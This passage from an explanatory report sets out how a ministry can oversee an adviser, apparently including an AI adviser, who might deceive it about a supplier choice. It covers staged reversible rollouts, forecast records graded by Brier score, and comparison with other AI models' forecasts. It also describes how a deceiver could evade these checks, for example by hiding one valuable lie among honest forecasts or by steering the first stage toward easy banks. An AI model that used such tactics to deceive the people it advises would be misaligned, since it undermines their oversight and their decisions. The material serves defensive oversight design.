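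People also watch most closely what affects them personally. Inviting more villagers to meetings reduced the theft of wages, which some of them might recover, but not the theft of materials. The banks might check their own migration costs carefully and leave the reliability of the whole system to somebody else.

The ministry shouldn't assume that the effects of several checks will add up. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, built on Olken's experiment and found that the invitations and comment forms reduced missing spending only where there was no audit. Banks that know auditors are coming may make less effort themselves.

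Calling independent customers takes days of staff time, and they may not reply. A deceiver could still succeed if B had warned its customers or if B's contracts discouraged them from criticising it. If B has never had a customer as large as the ministry, no existing customer can say how B would cope with one.

#### Options framed by someone else

The eighteen-month deadline excluded supplier A before the review began, and the adviser asked A to quote only for its basic package. The ministry could assign a different official to set the requirements and invite the bids before the adviser recommends anything. Both suppliers could then challenge the requirements in writing. A would have good reason to question the deadline and offer its faster package.

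Because both suppliers want a sale, the ministry also needs someone to argue for keeping the old system. The engineers who run it might do this well, although they may want to protect their jobs.

This arrangement requires a second person who understands payment systems, and it could delay the decision by several weeks. It also fails if that person gets the facts from the adviser. An official who asks the adviser how long the old system can last, and hears "eighteen months", may write the same deadline in good faith. The official should ask the engineers directly.

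#### A first stage the ministry can reverse

The minister could approve B for ten banks, keep the old system running, and decide about the rest after seeing the results. This would limit the damage from a bad choice and reduce what a deceiver could gain from a single lie. In the earlier example of random checks, the contract was worth 360 to a deceiver, and reviewers could not deter any deception worth more than 160. Three stages worth 120 each would fall below that limit, and reviewers could deter deception at each stage by checking it about 94 per cent of the time before approving the next.

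The money also has to depend on a real check. The villages in Olken's study received their funds in three payments of 40, 40 and 20 per cent, and an open village meeting had to approve the accounts before each of the last two. Only 30 to 50 people usually attended these meetings, most of them from the local elite. More than a quarter of the spending still went missing in villages without an announced audit.

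Running two systems at once is expensive. Suppose the first stage adds £20 million to the cost. If supplier B is a bad choice, the stage has an 80 per cent chance of revealing it, which would save £250 million. The stage then pays for itself only if B is at least 10 per cent likely to be a bad choice.

A deceiver could try to fill the first stage with small banks that are easy to move, so the ministry should choose the banks itself and include at least one large one. Even then, some faults appear only when every bank is using the system. The ministry can also lose the option to turn back if A withdraws its offer or the engineers who understand the old system leave. It would have to pay to keep both available.

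#### A record of forecasts and outcomes

The adviser could also give a probability for each important claim, such as B's chance of finishing on time. The ministry would later grade each forecast with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probability they believe.

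Suppose the adviser privately thinks B has a 20 per cent chance of finishing on time. Reporting 20 per cent gives an expected score of 0.16, while reporting 90 per cent gives a worse one, 0.65. The adviser can't avoid this penalty for exaggerating by knowing the scoring rule. Scoring also leaves specific predictions for an auditor who later reopens the file.

The record is easy to keep, but it takes years to become useful, and someone independent has to decide what counts as "on time". The ministry should also write the forecasting questions, or the adviser will choose easy ones. The ministry will never learn whether the forecast was right for the supplier it rejects.

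An adviser with one valuable lie to tell can still accept the penalty. If 50 honest forecasts have an average score of 0.10, one dishonest forecast that scores 0.81 raises the average only to about 0.11. Reviewers should therefore examine the forecasts behind the largest decisions separately, before the minister acts.

Reviewers could also compare an AI adviser's forecasts with those of other models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions with known outcomes, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because good forecasters all miss in the same direction when something unlikely happens. But if an adviser usually agrees with the other models and is far more optimistic about B, reviewers have good reason to ask why. The comparison won't reveal the problem if all the models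 overrate B.
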